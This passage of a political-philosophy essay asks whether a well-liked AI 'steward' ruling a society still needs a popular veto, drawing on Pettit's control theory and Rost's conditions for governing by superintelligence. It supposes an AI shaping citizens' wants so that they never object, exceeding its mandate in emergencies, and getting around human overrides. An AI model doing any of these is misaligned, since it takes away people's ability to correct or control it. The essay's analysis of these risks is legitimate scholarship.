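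Discontent can still be useful evidence about a ruler when contentment no longer is. In the second row of the table, an observer learns nothing about the ruler from the bare fact that people are unhappy, but complaints usually come with details. The woman who wanted a radio station can say what the steward refused her and what reason it gave, and others can then investigate that reason. They have much less to investigate in a happy neighbour's 9 out of 10. A ruler who shapes wants also has little motive to produce complaints, so a complaint probably has some other source, unless the ruler is cunning enough to allow a few for appearances.

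Complaints can also reveal misery that an average hides. If nine-tenths of the people rate their lives at 10 and the rest rate theirs at 0, the average is still 9. On Williams's account, the state owes each subject a justification, so it cannot answer the miserable tenth by pointing to everyone else's happiness. Still, a complaint is only a reason to look more closely. It may be mistaken, because people also resent good decisions, especially ones that end their privileges.

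### A good ruler without a right to rule

Even if the evidence left no doubt that the steward was good, the steward might still lack the right to rule, just as a doctor who is always right about a patient's diet has no right to lock the patient's fridge.

Williams would not reject the steward merely because nobody had elected it. He thought some non-liberal states had been legitimate, and that legitimacy comes in degrees. But he also held that a state must do more than keep order, that once someone questions a hierarchy that disadvantages people, its existence alone cannot justify it, and that in modern conditions only liberal states give an acceptable answer. The steward in version 2 therefore owes the woman who wants a radio station an explanation of why it should have the final say. Its excellent record can be part of that explanation because it shows that the steward decides well, but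 it does not show why the decision should belong to the steward rather than to her and her neighbours.

If she thinks the answer over and accepts it, her acceptance has some weight under Williams's principle, because the steward has not interfered with her wants. In version 1, it might have no weight.

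## What would put a check on an AI steward that everyone likes

In version 3 of the steward example, the woman who wants a radio station can get more than an explanation. If she persuades enough of her neighbours, the steward has to let her open one. But if nobody ever tries to overrule the steward, daily life is the same as in version 2, and the two societies differ only in what would happen if people objected.

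Republicans cannot dismiss this difference as hypothetical, because their objection to a kind master is also about what he could do if he chose. If a doorkeeper has standby control over a person he lets through, then people who could stop the steward but leave it alone have standby control over it. Someone who thinks a master's unused power takes nothing from his slave can be just as consistent, but only by treating the public's unused veto as no more than insurance and a few extra options.

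On Pettit's account, a landlord who doesn't know he could evict his tenant does not yet dominate her. By the same reasoning, a public that has forgotten its veto has no control over the steward, even if the veto is still in the constitution.

### Pettit's conditions for popular control

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) gives an everyday version of Ulysses and his sailors. A man who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad gives a friend his passport and tells her to return it only at a week's notice. When he asks for it on a Friday, she refuses, but she does not dominate him by doing so.

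Citizens cannot instruct a state in this way, because each shares it with millions of others and they never all agree on its terms. Pettit therefore asks for something weaker. Citizens must have equal access to a system of influence over the state, and that influence must push the state in a direction that everyone willing to live with others as equals is ready to accept. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) requires the influence to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

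Influence is individualized if every citizen has an equal share in it. A steward that obeyed only its engineers would fail this condition. Influence is unconditioned if it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or of anyone else. A steward that followed every vote because it enjoyed pleasing people would fail this one, since it could stop at any time. Influence is efficacious if it is strong enough to leave officials little room to impose their own will.

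Pettit proposes the "tough luck" test to judge whether popular control is strong enough. Every government makes decisions that some people hate, such as building a prison next to their town. Popular control is strong enough if the residents have good reason to regard the decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. Pettit adds that the test does not depend on how they feel, since they may wrongly suspect a plot. The decision can pass even if an official disliked the town, as long as the proper procedure would have put the prison there anyway.

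A reliably kind steward makes this test harder to apply. In version 2, the woman who wants a radio station can be sure that the steward bears her no ill will. If only hostility or indifference matters, she has as much reason as the townspeople to call the refusal bad luck, even though nobody controls the steward. Pettit suggests an answer in his 2019 chapter, where he imagines a committee that always decides on grounds every citizen considers relevant. He says the committee still dominates them because nothing forces it to decide that way. By this reasoning, the refusal in version 2 was not bad luck, because the steward answered to no one. We can therefore use the tough luck test to judge whether a system of control is strong enough, but not to persuade someone who doubts that a kind ruler needs controlling.

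A single veto over new laws would not be enough for Pettit. He wants to deny the state the power to keep people inside its borders, to choose whatever laws it likes, and to treat similar people differently. A constitutional right to leave stops the state from keeping people in, and elections and public protest limit its choice of laws. Preventing unequal treatment requires general and stable laws, and judges who do not answer to the rest of the government. The steward runs the courts as well as the police and the money supply, so people who could veto its laws might still be unable to help one woman whose savings it had frozen. Version 3 needs somebody other than the steward to hear her case.

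The right to leave would not be a sufficient check on its own. Pettit accepts that an employer would not dominate workers who could easily move to an equally good job elsewhere. But a country that lets people leave cannot make another country admit them, and moving frees them only if the new government does not dominate them too. If stewards ran every country, people who left one steward's power would come under another's.

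Another way to avoid the problem would be to build a steward with no will of its own. *Digital Domination* reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination, because algorithms have no wills and would remove the discretion, moods and pride of officials. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithms. Pettit doubts that a robot without a will could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. That doubt has little force against the steward, which is stipulated to adapt very well. His stronger objection is that unless people can reconsider the arrangement, later generations will live under the will of whoever installed the robot. So even a steward that only carries out its founders' wishes needs a check.

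### Influence and direction

Pettit distinguishes control from influence. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) repeats the example of a man who stands in a road junction waving his arms. He influences the traffic, but a police officer who does the same controls it, because her signals give it a pattern. On Pettit's account, people control a government only if their influence gives its decisions a direction they actually accept, rather than one they ought to accept. Ingham considers this a virtue, since control over something should make it respond to the attitudes one really has. But this standard gives no more protection in version 1 than Pettit's early interests test did.

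Ingham also argues that Pettit's model of democracy gives people less control than Pettit promises. In the model, public debate gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and institutions stop the government from violating them. But a policy can comply with all of these norms even if nobody accepts the policy itself.

Ingham proves this with sets of permitted options, but a school can illustrate it. Suppose the steward can fill places at a popular school by auction, lottery or exam, and prefers them in that order. Ann and Ben both believe that every child must have a fair chance, which rules out the auction. Ben also believes that the ablest children should get the places. The only norm they share permits a lottery or an exam, so the steward holds a lottery, which Ben dislikes. Ben later replaces both of his norms with the view that every child must have exactly the same chance, which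 permits only a lottery. He and Ann both still object to an auction, but they no longer share a norm that forbids it. Ben's change of mind in favour of the lottery therefore leads the steward to replace it with an auction.

Ingham's theorem generalises the example. If shared norms constrain a government in this way, either it will sometimes respond perversely to changes in people's views, or one citizen's norms will determine its policy whatever the others think. A vote to block the auction avoids this problem, because Ann and Ben can both vote against the auction without agreeing on why.

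Directing a steward is harder than blocking what it does. Pettit points out that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. Suppose Ann wants a new hospital and a new school, Ben wants only the hospital, and Cara wants only the school. Two vote for the hospital, two vote for the school, and two vote against building both. Even an obedient steward could not carry out all three decisions. People who want to direct the steward, and not just stop it, need a way to work out a coherent plan.

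### A veto that nobody uses

A veto that people would never choose to use is different from one that would fail if they used it, but a peaceful society cannot tell from its own history which it has. Similarly, a fire extinguisher that has hung unused for ten years may work, but the lack of fires is no evidence that it does.

Even an apparent success can make a check look stronger than it is. Rost gives an example from the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something better left to member states. If enough of them object, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it does not have to withdraw it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, the first time there were enough objections to force a review. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal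 lacked support among the governments in the Council, not because it accepted the objections.

| Why nobody uses the veto | Would it stop the steward if they did? | Do people control the steward? |
|---|---|---|
| They have considered its decisions and approve of them | Yes | Yes |
| They can no longer judge its decisions | Yes | They can stop it but not direct it |
| It has shaped their wants so that they never try | Yes | No, because it controls whether they try |
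| They don't know that it would ignore them | No | No |

People who have lost the skill to judge a steward's decisions can still halt it when it frightens them. That is valuable, but they cannot tell which decisions to halt. Like the man waving his arms at the junction, they can affect what happens but cannot direct it. They may lose the skill in some areas before others. The woman's neighbours can understand the case for a radio station long after they can no longer follow how the steward manages the currency.

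People usually learn to judge work by doing it. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people without the program has the experience to set its score aside. If every judge had always used the program, nobody would have much basis for disagreeing with the score, even though the rule would be the same. To keep its veto over the steward useful, a society might need to leave some real cases to people, including cases that the steward would decide better.

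People also need facts that the steward has not selected. Pettit's institutions include independent auditors and separate bodies that publish economic data. Rost thinks a superintelligent ruler could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about. An average satisfaction of 9 out of 10 is one such measure.

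If the steward has shaped people's wants so that they never use their veto, their control over the steward is not unconditioned. The steward would give way if they objected, but it also decides whether they will ever want to. Raising children to find the idea of overruling the steward faintly disgusting undermines the veto in this way, while honest argument that people can check does not.

A working veto also needs a procedure that everybody knows. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, argued that a despot's subjects keep him in power by paying his taxes and obeying his laws, so they could bring him down by stopping. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because each subject obeys expecting the others to, and they have no shared plan for stopping together. So in version 3, even if the people vastly outnumber the steward's machines, they need to know who can call a vote, who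 counts it and what follows from the result. La Boétie's argument would be even weaker against a steward with automated police, because such a steward would need much less cooperation from its subjects than a human despot does.

Contented people may also be too comfortable to use a veto. A time limit on the steward's powers would apply even if nobody was unhappy. Roman dictators held office for at most six months, and Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. A steward's powers could similarly lapse unless people voted to renew them. A happy population would probably renew them every time, and might stop thinking about the vote, but the steward could no longer keep its powers just because nobody objected.

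### A ruler far cleverer than its overseers

Rost asks whether arrangements like these could constrain a superintelligence. His imagined ruler has authority over a limited field, such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, its mandate must be renewed regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. As designed, it is closer to version 3 than to version 2. Rost evaluates it by six conditions he considers necessary.

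| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict | What might mend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its authority | Structural failure | New political theory |
| Accountability | It shows its reasoning, answers for it and faces sanctions | Fails for now | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved | Technical progress |
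| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure | Limits that independent reviewers enforce |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Structural failure | Several systems that check one another |

Rost compares the AI steward with a central bank, which also has more expertise than the politicians who oversee it. The bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Each safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. Rost argues that a very large gap in ability would weaken all of them together, because each requires overseers who can judge the steward's work for themselves. More committees would not help much if none of them could judge that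 work.

The limits on the ruler's field are especially fragile when people like the ruler. Rost describes how legislatures that had seen it do well might hand it one new task after another, each by a proper vote, until they had little left to decide. In an emergency, it might exceed its mandate and succeed so well that people approved afterwards. It could also point out, correctly, that the problems in its own field depended on decisions in others. None of this requires bad faith. A constitution could slow the process by making new transfers of power difficult, and independent judges could rule on the boundaries, so Rost thinks better design might fix this failure.

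Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on why people cannot follow the ruler's reasons. If they merely lack tools for inspecting its reasoning, better tools may solve the problem. If human minds could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it, the failure is permanent. Rost expects the failure to be permanent, because a ruler that confined itself to thoughts people could follow would lose much of its advantage. But people can sometimes check a conclusion they could never have reached, as they can check that a key opens a lock without knowing how to make the key. It is uncertain how much of government can be checked this way, and Rost suggests confining such a ruler to fields where people can judge it by results.

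The verdict on non-domination seems too pessimistic if the veto really works. People can dismiss a ruler they do not understand, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery. Rost objects that a ruler so much more capable than its overseers could get around their formal power to override it. He may be right, but then the veto does not work and the society is not in version 3. If the steward cannot evade the veto, its people can contest its decisions, though they may contest the wrong ones, and so it does not dominate them.

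Current calls for human control of AI don't settle these matters. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them generally to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Its tests of legitimate power are whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. In November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Anthropic's stated reason for oversight would lose its force if a model's values proved excellent, but a republican's reason would not. Burnham's "always" is closer to the republican position, though control by "humans" could still mean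 control by a few of them.

### Two losses that a veto does not prevent

Suppose the veto works, everyone shares in it equally, and people understand the steward well enough to use it. Two objections remain, and neither depends on domination.

According to J Stone's summary of *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue accepts that the common objections to epistocracy (rule by those who know best) may not apply to rule by AI, but argues that AI rule would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. A people that argues about slavery for decades and finally abolishes it has done something admirable together. If a steward had abolished slavery as soon as it took power, the people would have gained a better law but achieved nothing. A veto does not change this, because merely letting a good reform go ahead is not much of an achievement.

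A defender of the steward can object that the slaves suffered for the achievement. They remained slaves during those decades of argument, and they would hardly have refused freedom so that their masters could win it for them. This reply is convincing where delay would seriously harm someone. It is less convincing for questions such as how a town should honour its dead or what it owes distant strangers beyond the minimum, which people could take years to answer well without injuring anyone. The steward could leave such questions to them. It could also advise them on graver questions and let them act, though it would then have to decide how long to let them fail before intervening.

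Patchen Markell (2008) gives the other objection in *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination*. He distinguishes domination, which concerns who controls what happens, from what he calls usurpation, which concerns whether people are involved in it. Suppose the steward takes over the library and flood defences that a village's residents used to run, and does both jobs better. The villagers still control their affairs, because they can overrule the steward at any time. But they never want to, and they no longer take part in those affairs. After twenty years, none of them has repaired a flood wall or argued about which books to buy.

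The defender can reply that nobody stopped the villagers from taking part. Many people are glad to hand decisions over, and some participants in the experiments on choosing would pay to do so. Existing democracies also leave most of the work to officials, and committee meetings take a lot of time. On this view, involvement is worthwhile for those who enjoy it, and others should be free not to take part.

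This reply is only as strong as the villagers' chances of taking the library back. They would need some money, a building and people who remember how to run a library, as well as the power to block the steward's decisions, because running a library also means starting things. One villager cannot restore the old arrangement alone, because it needs other people to take part. If her neighbours all prefer the steward's library, there may no longer be a meeting for her to go to.
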